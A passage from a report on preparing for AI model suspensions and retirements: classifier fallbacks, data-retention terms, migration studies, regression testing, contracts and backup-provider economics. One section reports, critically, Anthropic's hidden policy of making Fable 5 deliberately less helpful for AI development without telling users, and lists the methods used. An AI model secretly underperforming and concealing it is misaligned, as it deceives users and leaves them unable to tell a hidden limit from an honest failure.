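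Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains the current rules for classifier blocks. In the apps, an Opus model normally answers the blocked request, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so text that someone else wrote can trigger a block. Requests that try to extract the model's private reasoning get no fallback.

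Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a stop reason with code 200, which normally means success, so a program that looks only for error codes could treat the request as completed. Developers can see the block if they check for it, but their customers may see only a missing answer.

Applications can also switch users to a different model. In July, after Fable 5 had returned, a user of the coding application Cursor filed a bug report, *Fable 5 selection switches to Composer and re-enables Composer model*. The user had turned off every model except Fable 5, but Cursor silently used its own Composer model. This seems to have been a fault, not a policy, but to the user it would have looked the same as a deliberate hidden restriction. One report doesn't show how common the problem was.

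### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately weakened the model's help with building advanced AI and chose not to tell users when this happened. The limits applied to work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train a large model across many machines. Anthropic disclosed the policy in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

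Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay in a newsletter on AI research, quotes the passage. Anthropic listed three methods for making the model less effective:

- It could modify the user's prompt.
- It could use steering vectors, which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction while it is answering.
- It could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour by training only a small number of parameters.

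The system card shows that Fable 5 itself answered, but less helpfully. Quiroz-Gutierrez incorrectly describes the result as a switch to a less capable model.

Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. After people objected, Anthropic added that it wanted to protect America's lead in AI chips and the software that runs them.

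According to Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Anthropic put the share of developers affected at 0.03%. But the limits applied to a particular kind of work, so the share could be much higher among people who do it. For example, if one developer in 500 trained AI models and all the affected developers came from that group, the limits would affect 15% of the group.

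Ready, who runs a small travel app and trains some of its AI components himself, objected that ordinary companies now use techniques that only AI laboratories used a few years ago. If Claude gave him bad advice, he could not tell whether the model had made a mistake, his problem had no solution, or a hidden limit had taken effect.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose Fable 5 normally fails 20% of hard tasks, and a hidden limit raises that to 40%. A developer who tries five such tasks will see at least two failures 66% of the time with the limit, but also 26% of the time without it. Two failures in five would be very weak evidence of a limit, and few people would run the dozens of tests needed to be reasonably sure.

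Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Interconnects accepted the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology but thought the hidden filter looked like a way to protect the company's market position. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI's self-improvement, it should stop using its best model for its own frontier research and let everyone else have it.

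The day after the launch, Anthropic agreed to stop hiding the restrictions. It promised that blocked requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), while warning that users might see more false positives. Fortune also reported that developers had complained earlier in the year about unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which they said had made it worse.

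*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's fuller explanation for hiding the safeguard. According to the company, people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what gets past it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to build. A hidden one can be narrower, which let Anthropic launch quickly with few false positives. This is an advantage, but Anthropic already used visible blocks for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where determined attackers have at least as much reason to probe. Hiding the safeguard allowed an earlier launch, but honest users lost the chance to notice a mistake and try another tool.

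Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely, but it still applies to a narrow set of tasks on the current Fable models, with Opus 5 as the fallback. No known incident or government order prompted it, so it is good evidence of Anthropic's own approach. It is harder to tell how much Anthropic acted out of caution and how much to hold back competitors, since the same limit would serve both aims.

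### Data retention as a condition of access

Anthropic also required anyone using Fable 5 to let it keep every prompt and output for 30 days. It needs the stored data to investigate jailbreaks and to detect attacks spread across several requests, each of which may look harmless on its own. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic acknowledged that the policy carries "real costs for us with customers".

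Many businesses had negotiated agreements that Anthropic would keep none of their data. The new rule overrode those agreements for Fable 5 and offered no way to opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026). Anthropic says it won't train models on the stored data, records every time an employee looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. However, it can keep material for up to two years if its safety systems flag it, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

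The rule also overrode Bedrock's usual practice of keeping data inside Amazon's infrastructure. AWS told customers that if they opted in to Fable 5, their data would leave its "data and security boundary" and Anthropic's rules would require human review. At launch, customers had to opt in by sending a command because Amazon had not yet built an opt-in button.

A condition like this may work much like a ban for a law firm or hospital that can't share its records. Microsoft temporarily stopped its employees from using Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, even though it was selling the model to others. The rule also seems to have caused technical failures. In *Model routing in the IDE*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reported that every Fable 5 request failed with a data retention error, even after they had turned on data sharing.

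Forrester noted that the government's early-access period in the June 2 executive order is also 30 days, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility had moved closer together. The matching number is weak evidence of a connection, because the order concerns unreleased models, not customers' conversations. Anthropic's explanation is enough to account for the rule.

By September the data retention requirement had been relaxed. GitHub (2026) announced that data would be retained by default for Claude Fable 5.1, but that certain eligible enterprise customers could use the model without retention. Large customers may therefore get an exemption that is unavailable to a small firm with equally sensitive data.

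### What outsiders can check

Researchers found the hidden limits on Fable 5 because Anthropic had described them in its system card. If a provider discloses nothing, customers have to work out from the model's behaviour whether something has changed. Abraham and Bucknall studied how much information providers publish that would help customers do this. They examined nine companies that offer their own models, from OpenAI to the smaller AI21, and seven hosts that run models for others, including Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI.

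One scorecard has 29 questions for the model companies, including whether a customer can request a fixed version of a model, whether the company announces changes, and whether it links its safety tests to the version on sale. The mean score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

The companies did well on publishing documents and badly on connecting them to the product:

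| What the provider does | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Shows which version each general model name currently points to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Lets outsiders match the model they are using to its published evaluation | 0 |

OpenAI published a detailed safety report on two GPT-5 systems it called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers can request a version of GPT-5 dated August 7, 2025, but the report doesn't establish whether OpenAI tested that version. A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it replaced the underlying model through ten documented releases over 19 months.

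Better identification is technically possible. The host Replicate labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a customer who has recorded the code can later confirm that the version hasn't changed. For a closed model, though, a full check would also have to cover the instructions and filters around it.

One person scored all the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. Nobody scored them independently a second time, so a stricter or more generous scorer might have produced a different average. The finding that no provider allows a full match is more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples, but they relied on public documents and ordinary API access and could see only part of Meta's service. The scores measure disclosure, not how often providers change models secretly, so a company with a low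 score may never have done so.

Contracts can also discourage customers from checking for themselves. Six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be used to restrict it. Cohere, which had the second-highest point total, bars access to its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access in July 2025 under a clause about competing products, and benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to news reports at the time.

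### Notice, refunds and the terms of service

Published commitments on notice mostly cover planned retirements. The AWS documentation page *Claude Fable 5* gives an end-of-life date of "no sooner than" June 9, 2027, and a legacy period of "at least 6 months". These terms and Anthropic's 60-day notice period apply to retirements, not suspensions, so they gave customers no warning of the June 12 suspension. Forrester adds that the law may bar a provider from giving notice, though Anthropic was able to explain the suspension publicly.

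Each platform sets its own retirement dates, so the same model can be retired months apart on different platforms. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon listed its version until September 10, 143 days later.

Refunds matter less to customers who pay by use, because they owe nothing while a model is off. Their losses come from interrupted work, broken products and the cost of switching. Subscribers, however, keep paying. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic apologised for the disruption but did not mention refunds or credits.

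Subscribers got some of their lost time back. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in several subscription plans for 14 days, from June 9 to June 22, but the suspension ended this on the fourth day. When the model returned, Anthropic included it again from July 1 to July 7, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit. Subscribers thus had the model on 11 days, three fewer than planned. Anthropic did not describe the extra week as compensation.

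Anthropic says it does not charge for a cybersecurity request that its classifier blocks before any output, but it does charge for such blocks when the classifier concerns biology, frontier AI development or distillation. It charges for these to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive, and says these categories have the fewest false positives. A biologist whose harmless question triggers the classifier still pays for the refusal, and pays again if Opus answers.

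The terms AWS published on June 9 for the launch of Fable 5 were simpler. If a harmful prompt went to Opus 4.8, the customer paid only the Opus price. If the block came in the middle of a conversation, the customer paid Fable prices up to that point and Opus prices afterwards.

### Users who lost GPT-4o

When a provider removes a model, some users lose a conversational style they prefer as well as a working tool. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored the older model after users protested. It later acknowledged that some of them needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

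In between, OpenAI sometimes moved users to another model without their asking. Its head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the service could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. Users also could not keep the final version of GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI removed it there four days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024.

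Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts on X between August 2025 and March 2026. About 23,000 posts gave a clear reason for keeping the model or opposing its removal, and a post could count towards two reasons:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
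| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a shared working history | 11.4% |

Many people objected to how OpenAI had made the decision or thought the replacement was worse, so the protest was about more than emotional attachment. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, which suggests that the people posting wanted to prevent the change more than to get help adapting to it.

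These percentages do not describe GPT-4o users in general. People who used the hashtag had already joined a campaign, and those who happily moved to GPT-5 had little reason to post. The average account wrote almost ten posts, so a few enthusiasts could strongly influence the results. Wu also left out replies and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts. The study is good evidence of what campaigners argued, but it cannot show how many users the retirement harmed or how badly.

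### China's companion rules

In China, rules that took effect on July 15, 2026 affected many companion services at once. Five state agencies issued them on April 10 for AI services that imitate human personalities and offer sustained emotional interaction. The rules forbid providers from encouraging emotional dependence or offering virtual partners and relatives to minors. They also set requirements for notice of termination, copies of users' data and channels for appeal.

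Several large providers restricted or shut down the companions that users had created, while others kept operating with changes. Providers also gave different amounts of notice, and some let users export their conversations.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, analysed 89 posts, 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies about losing AI companions on RedNote, a Chinese social network, from April 10 to August 10. Some users moved their companions to other services or tried to rebuild them on their own computers, which required equipment and skills that many people lacked. Saving the conversation records often wasn't enough, because a new model given the old text could still fail to recall shared memories or talk in the familiar way.

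Users also argued about who was responsible. Some reasoned that if one company could keep operating under the rules, another company's shutdown must have been its own choice. Others replied that the surviving services had different functions, safeguards or intended users. Both arguments have some merit. A shared law alone can't explain why companies acted differently, but a service built around virtual romance may have faced much higher compliance costs than one that offered casual conversation.

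Yuan and colleagues set out to study how people understood the change, and their sample suits that purpose. It can't show how many users grieved, moved to another service or didn't care, because RedNote's users are mostly young and urban, and people who felt embarrassed about a companion may not have posted. Users' posts also can't establish why a company closed a service, which would require evidence from the companies or regulators. Yuan and colleagues do not claim that the rules caused any particular shutdown.

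## How customers prepare for losing a model

Providers normally announce a retirement in advance, so retirements offer the best evidence of how customers prepare to lose a model. For *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-hosting site GitHub for changes that moved applications off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 changes in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of these changes to an official retirement and studied timing using the 3,933 that concerned models already shut down.

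Two researchers then checked 300 of the matched changes by hand. Only 62% were actual migrations, while others updated a list of models or mentioned the name in passing. After correcting for this, Kim estimated that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date. Only 27% of those late migrations came within a month of the shutdown.

The two researchers classed 40% of the late migrations as repairs to a live product and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, so the 82% figure doesn't mean that 82% of the applications broke while people were using them. Kim also couldn't see projects that were abandoned or that moved without naming the old model. A bank probably looks after its software better than a hobbyist does, but the study is still good evidence that announcing a retirement doesn't get most developers to act in time.

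### Does longer notice help?

Developers generally moved earlier when they had more notice, though there were clear exceptions:

| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

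In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly 60%. But the estimate is based on only 13 retirements, and Anthropic gave shorter notice than OpenAI, so other differences between the two companies' customers could explain part of the effect. The Assistants API was also unusual because customers had to rewrite code to leave it, which may have encouraged them to plan. Longer notice probably helps, but it's hard to say how much.

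Most developers had written the model's name directly into their program, and 94% of the migrations changed source code. Among the 2,236 changes that named a new model, only 8% moved to a different provider, and another 16% added a second provider alongside the first. Experience didn't seem to help much. Kim found 85 projects that had gone through more than one retirement, and 73% of their changes were late, both the first time and afterwards.

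Some developers had installed an abstraction layer, software that sits between an application and the models so that developers can change the model in one place. About 70% of their migrations were late, compared with 72% for projects without a layer. The small difference makes sense because a layer makes switching easier, but somebody still has to read the notice and decide to switch.

Kim also concludes that these layers made the fix smaller, but the evidence for that is weaker. The median fix added 20 lines of code in projects that already had a layer and 164 in projects that built one during the migration, but only 8 in projects that never had one, usually because they just replaced one model name with another. Larger applications may be more likely to have layers, which would hide any reduction in the size of the fix.

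### Why a suspension is harder to prepare for

Before a retirement, a customer can run the old model and its replacement side by side. A sudden suspension prevents this comparison, so a customer who wants to test a replacement properly needs to have saved examples of the old model's output.

A suspended model may come back. In June, customers didn't know how long Fable 5 would be gone, so each had to guess whether switching was worth the trouble.

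Kim's figures might overstate how slowly customers would react to a suspension. A shutdown that makes the news is harder to miss than an email about an old model, and some of the late projects may have been half abandoned. But most of the migrations Kim studied were easy moves to a successor from the same provider.

Companies report that replacing a model takes much longer than changing a few lines of code. In October 2026, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% of them worked for a company that had replaced the model in a live application during the past year. Of these, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it was close to changing a setting. For 45%, either the new model performed worse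 and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to the old model, which isn't possible while that model is suspended.

Kim's report of small code changes and Marshall's of long projects can both be accurate, because replacing a model's name in the code takes minutes, but the company then has to test the application and fix what no longer works. In Kim's study, the median migration added 6 lines of code for an application that only sent prompts and 693 for one built on a fine-tuned model, which the customer had trained further on its own examples. That extra training doesn't carry over to a replacement. Marshall says PayPal now does less fine-tuning partly for this reason.

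### Listing and ranking every use of a model

Customers should start preparing by listing every place they use a model. Forrester recommends recording each workflow whose code specifies a single model. A useful list would also include the exact version, the cloud service that supplies it, and the person who receives the provider's notices. Kim found that some developers learned of a retirement only when their requests started to fail, and pointed out that a notice may go to a contractor who set up the account and has since left.

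Kim suggests automating part of this work with a program that compares the model names in a company's code with the providers' retirement lists and raises an alarm before the shutdown date. It would catch retirements but give no warning of a suspension.

Bought software is harder to check because the customer can't see inside it. Forrester advises asking each supplier for a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components) that includes AI models. The customer should also ask how the supplier chooses models, how it announces changes, and whether it has tested its own fallback. In *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, an IBM Institute for Business Value survey of 1,000 executives, only 9% said they had an excellent understanding of their AI dependencies. IBM markets products as solutions to this problem, so it has an interest in the result, but the figure is consistent with Kim's finding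 that many developers were caught unprepared.

The next step is to rank the uses. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* proposes ranking them by four things: how important the work is to the business, how much the model does without supervision, whether mistakes can be undone, and how much the work depends on that particular model. An invented company might end up with a list like this:

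| Use | If it stops for a day | If the fallback makes a mistake | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies that staff check | Customers wait longer | Staff correct the draft | Switch at once |
| Summarising contracts | Lawyers read the full text | A missed clause could be expensive | Switch, but check every summary |
| Paying suppliers automatically | Payments arrive late | The money may be gone | Stop, and have staff pay urgent bills |
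| Labelling old documents | Nothing much happens | Someone repeats the work | Wait for the model to return |

The most important task isn't always the best one to switch to another model automatically. Paying suppliers matters more than drafting replies, but a wrong payment is harder to fix than a late one.

### Choosing a replacement

Verint, which makes software for call centres, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. The system answers questions from a set of documents and is supposed to admit when it can't find an answer. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the company chose a replacement:

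1. They listed models that had passed Verint's checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost.
2. They dropped models that couldn't reliably produce the format the software needed.
3. They compared each remaining model's answers with the old model's, and counted how often it declined to answer.
4. They dropped models that were slower, declined too often or weren't clearly at least as accurate.
5. They checked the style of the answers and tried to fix problems by changing the instructions.
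6. They picked a combination that covered every region and type of task.

The second step eliminated both of OpenAI's open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but adding examples of the right format to its instructions quickly fixed it. A fallback model can fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, and sometimes an hour of testing is enough to find a simple fix.

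Verint used another model to grade most of the answers because hiring people to grade them all would have been slow and expensive. Three people checked a sample to measure how often the automatic grader was wrong. On Verint's own test questions, the best grader accepted 90.5% of the answers that people considered correct, but also 37.5% of those they considered wrong.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. If p is the true share of correct answers, the grader will accept a share of

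0.905p + 0.375(1 − p) = 0.375 + 0.53p

Suppose the grader accepts 80% of the old model's answers and 75% of the new one's. Then about 80% and 71% are actually correct, so a 5-point gap in the grades corresponds to a gap of about 9 points in accuracy. Casey and colleagues used a more careful statistical method that also accounted for the small number of test questions.

They chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for tasks that involved files. Anthropic's newer Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate, but it cost more and wasn't available in every region. Most of Verint's instructions to the old model also worked well on the new ones, and several attempts to rewrite them for Nova 2 Lite brought no clear improvement. This is encouraging, but answering questions from supplied documents is probably easier to move to a new model than a long task that uses many tools.

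Verint did this before a planned shutdown. A customer preparing for a suspension could use the same steps, but should finish the legal, privacy and security checks in advance, since these can take longer than the technical work.

### Testing for what gets worse

Regression testing means running a fixed set of tasks before and after a change to find anything that has stopped working. To test a fallback model this way, a customer would save a few hundred real requests, define an acceptable answer to each, and run the requests on both the current model and the fallback.

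An average score isn't enough to show whether a replacement model will handle a customer's tasks as well as the old one. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested three successive OpenAI models on the same 900 public questions, 50 times each. It counted a question as reliably worse if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but the newer model was reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions and reliably better on 11.3%. A customer whose business depended on tasks like those in the 8.3% would have had worse results after upgrading.

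Xu and Wu asked each question 50 times because a model can give different answers to the same request. Suppose the old model succeeds at a task 90% of the time and the new one only 60%. If a customer tries each model once, there is a 58% chance that both succeed or both fail, so nothing seems to have changed. The chance that the old model succeeds and the new one fails is only 36%, and in the remaining 6% of cases the worse model looks better. Many companies couldn't afford to run every task 50 times, but they could repeat the few tasks where a mistake would do the most damage.

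The measured effect of switching models also depends on how strictly the answers are marked. Moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the score for following instructions by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points under looser marking that ignored small differences in format. The switch could therefore break a program that expects an exact format, even though a person reading the answers might never notice a change.

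In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose separate pass marks for different kinds of risk. A tool that writes code might have to pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce the right format every time, and never fail a security test. If it misses any of these marks, the company reviews the model before using it. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that the marks are a matter of judgement. If the marks are too strict, the company may reject a useful fallback in an emergency.

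### When the fallback comes from the same provider

An older model from the same provider is often the easiest fallback. The customer already has an account and a contract, and the two models usually accept requests in the same form. In June, customers at least had this option, because Opus 4.8 stayed available while Fable 5 was off.

Models from the same company can behave too differently to be interchangeable. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra information that another program might not expect. Results were more stable on tasks involving databases and logins. The team ran this small test by hand through Anthropic's website, so it can't show how common such differences are.

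The older model may also be too weak. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* warns that going back to one is rarely enough to sustain critical work. This is a general opinion offered without figures, but it fits the experience of the ServeTheHome writer whose project stopped because Opus was less accurate. It probably applies most to customers who chose the newest model because no other could do the job. A company that uses an advanced model to sort emails could switch to the previous generation with little trouble.

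The more serious weakness is that a fallback from the same provider protects against a problem with one model but not against a problem with the company, which can make both models unavailable. For example, Opus would have been useless as a fallback for another Claude model at the federal agencies that the administration had told to stop using Anthropic's models.

### Deciding what should stop

Gartner advises customers whose model becomes unavailable to pause tasks that can't tolerate lower quality, different safety behaviour or a different way of using tools. It also advises them to decide for themselves which tasks to pause rather than rely on the provider's automatic fallback, because the provider doesn't know which tasks are risky.

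Other tasks can go back to people, if there are enough of them. Suppose a model handles 1,000 insurance claims a day and a trained employee can handle 40. The company would need 25 employees to replace the model. If it has only five, they can handle 200 urgent claims a day, and the rest will have to wait. A company should work out beforehand how many people it would need, especially if the staff who used to do the job have left.

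A system that stops should also make that obvious. In Kim's study, about 8% of the genuine migrations involved a failure that the software had hidden, for example by turning the error into an apologetic chat message. One application meant to identify dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Programmers write such code so that users won't see an error, but it can also keep the company from noticing the failure.

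### What to ask for in a contract

The law firm Bristows found in *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) that most providers' standard terms leave customers with the risk of a government suspension. The firm explains that contracts often treat a government order as force majeure, an event outside the provider's control that excuses it from supplying the service, though the customer may still have to pay.

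Bristows recommends asking for proper notice, a duty to try to overcome the disruption, and prompt restoration when the law allows. It also suggests a right to leave without a penalty, and a lower price if the customer has to use a weaker model. But in Bristows' experience, providers negotiate only if a deal is large or strategic enough, so a small company would probably do better to spend its time testing a fallback.

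A contract can't make a provider break the law to keep a model running. If a government order takes effect immediately, a promise of advance notice is worth little unless the provider has to pay the customer for breaking it.

Other contract terms make it easier to leave. Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* (2026) advises customers to consider what they would need in order to change providers within 90 to 180 days. These needs include their prompts, test questions, test results and logs, and help from the old provider at agreed prices. Customers should already hold copies of the prompts, test material and logs in case of a sudden suspension, because a right to export the test questions is of little use if the system that stores them is switched off too.

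British banks already have to plan for both model retirements and suspensions. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS2/21* sets out what the regulator expects when financial firms rely on outside suppliers. According to a summary by the trade body UK Finance (2022), a firm's exit strategy for important services must cover both planned and "stressed" exits. A model's retirement resembles a planned exit and a suspension resembles a stressed one, so a bank that has prepared only for retirements still needs a plan for suspensions.

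### Rehearsing the switch

A company can't be sure its plan works until it has tried it. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports that 94% of more than 300 IT decision-makers were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, but only 32% tested those plans monthly. The survey came from Keepit, which sells backup services. A company that tests every three months may also be well prepared. Still, many companies find that an ordinary model swap takes weeks, so the respondents' confidence is weak evidence that their plans would work.

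A rehearsal can reveal problems that tests of single questions miss. Many companies use a gateway, a program that sends requests to another model when the first one fails. *ContinuityBench* (2026) points out that existing gateways treat each request separately. If a customer has spent ten minutes explaining a billing problem to a chatbot, the new model may receive only the last message, such as "Yes, that one," and answer it without the rest of the conversation. To avoid this, the application has to keep its own copy of the conversation and send it to the new model.

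For a realistic rehearsal, a company could block its main model in a test system without warning the team, and time the recovery. It could then send a small share of real work to the fallback model for a day, which would also show whether the fallback account allows enough requests. Many other customers may switch to the same fallback during a real suspension, so it would be wise to arrange spare capacity.

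### What a tested fallback is worth

An illustrative company has 12 workflows that earn $2,000 a day each, and all of them depend on one model. If the model disappears for 18 days and the company does nothing, it loses

12 × $2,000 × 18 = $432,000

Now suppose the customer has a tested fallback that takes one day to start and then provides 90% of the normal value. The customer loses $24,000 on the first day and $2,400 on each of the other 17 days, or $64,800 in total. The fallback saves $367,200. If keeping the fallback ready costs $60,000 a year, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of such a suspension is above about 16% ($60,000 ÷ $367,200).

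The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Loss without the fallback | Loss with it | Yearly chance at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $432,000 | $64,800 | 16% |
| The fallback loses 30% of the value | $432,000 | $146,400 | 21% |
| An unprepared company could switch after 10 days anyway | $259,200 | $64,800 | 31% |
| The fallback takes 14 days to start | $432,000 | $345,600 | 69% |
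| The suspension lasts 3 days | $72,000 | $28,800 | About 1.4 suspensions a year |

The speed of the switch matters more here than the quality of the fallback. Marshall's survey suggests that switching in one day is optimistic for a company that has picked a replacement model but hasn't adapted its software. If the switch took three weeks, Fable 5 would have returned before it was finished, and the fallback would have saved nothing.

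The main financial reason to rank workflows before buying backups for all of them is that protecting the most valuable ones can be worthwhile even when a suspension is unlikely. Suppose three of the 12 workflows earn $18,000 of the daily $24,000, and keeping a fallback ready costs $5,000 a year per workflow. Protecting those three costs $15,000 a year and saves $275,400 in an 18-day suspension, so it breaks even if the yearly chance of such a suspension is about 5%. Protecting the other nine costs $45,000 a year and saves $91,800, so it breaks even only if the chance is about 49%.

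There have been too few cases to reliably estimate the yearly chance of an 18-day suspension. A customer could consider separately how readily the provider withdraws its own models and how likely a government is to intervene. In June, only considering government intervention would have helped, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling Fable 5.

The fallback can also help during short outages and makes the next retirement easier, which may justify its cost even if an 18-day suspension is unlikely. The executives in IBM's survey reported an average of six AI-related disruptions in two years, most often because of problems with a supplier's service. However, the company can do some of the lost work after a suspension ends, so its real loss may be smaller than $432,000.

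### Several providers

A second provider is the obvious protection against losing the first. In IBM's survey, 72% of executives said they would accept 20% higher costs to keep several AI vendors. For a company that spends $300,000 a year on AI, that is $60,000, the same as the fallback in the example. Executives' survey answers may not match what they will actually pay for. IBM also found that companies with several vendors had mostly ended up with them by accident, because different departments or countries bought different products. If two departments use different vendors, neither department is protected unless somebody has prepared to move work between the vendors.

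Buying the same model from several cloud companies doesn't help much if the model is suspended. Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) that customers on the major cloud platforms lost Fable 5 at the same time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models from different providers tend to make the same mistakes, and that the correlation is stronger among models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may therefore overstate how diverse a system is. Shared mistakes are a serious problem if one model checks another's work. They matter less for a fallback, which only has to be available and good enough. A replacement that behaves much like the original may even be easier to adopt.

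For availability, the danger is an event that stops both providers at once. Suppose each has a 5% yearly chance of an 18-day suspension. If the two chances are independent, the suspensions have only about a 0.02% chance of overlapping in a given year. A 1% yearly chance of a government order covering both companies would be about 40 times larger. A second American provider would have been enough in June, but might not be if the government restricted all models above a certain level of ability.

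### Local open-weight models

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't depend on a provider to keep it available. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping lawfully obtained copies of the weights, along with the machines to run them. A company that waits for a crisis to download a copy may be too late, because governments can restrict the websites that distribute models. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and 179 technology founders and companies signed a letter asking it to preserve access.

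The best open-weight models can be hard to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that month, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary office server. Smaller models are cheaper and may be enough for routine work, as Verint found with Qwen3-32B. The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the task. In a joint British and American test on 41 recent software flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of them. Those closed models ran without their usual safeguards, so paying customers wouldn't have got the same results. Moonshot has since released a stronger model, but a security firm should still test whether an open-weight fallback can do its hardest work.

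A customer that runs a local model as a backup also takes on jobs that a provider would normally do, such as security, repairs and filtering dangerous requests. Expensive machines kept only for emergencies sit idle most of the time. Using the local model every day for simple tasks spreads their cost over more work and keeps the staff in practice.

### Foreign providers

Leaving American providers altogether could replace one political risk with another, and the customer would have to pay for the move. Some customers might have concluded after June that they should do this, an instinct Forrester calls "understandable and wrong". European and Chinese providers are subject to their own governments and export rules, and an American company using a Chinese model may have to worry more about the Chinese government getting access to its data. A foreign model may also still run on American chips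 or in an American company's data centre.

The argument is convincing against replacing an American provider with a single foreign one, but much weaker against using a foreign provider as a backup, which Forrester recommends exploring. Both models are less likely to be blocked in the same month if they are under different governments. A foreign backup most benefits customers outside the United States, whom the June order named directly as foreign nationals.

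Customers have few countries to choose from, though. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced AI, and that the 50 top-ranked models all come from those two countries. A European hospital that wants to avoid both countries would probably have to accept a weaker model.

The options protect against different events:

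| Backup | Still works if | May fail if | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model from another cloud company | One cloud service breaks down | The provider suspends the model | Little protection against orders |
| Older model from the same provider | The provider suspends one model | An order covers the whole company | Possibly weaker answers |
| Second provider in the same country | One company is blocked | A national rule covers both | Testing and maintaining two systems |
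| Foreign provider | The first country's government restricts its own providers | The second country imposes controls, or the customer's own country bans the service | Data and legal risks |
| Local open-weight model | Any provider stops its service | The customer's machines fail, or a law forbids its use | Hardware and skilled staff |

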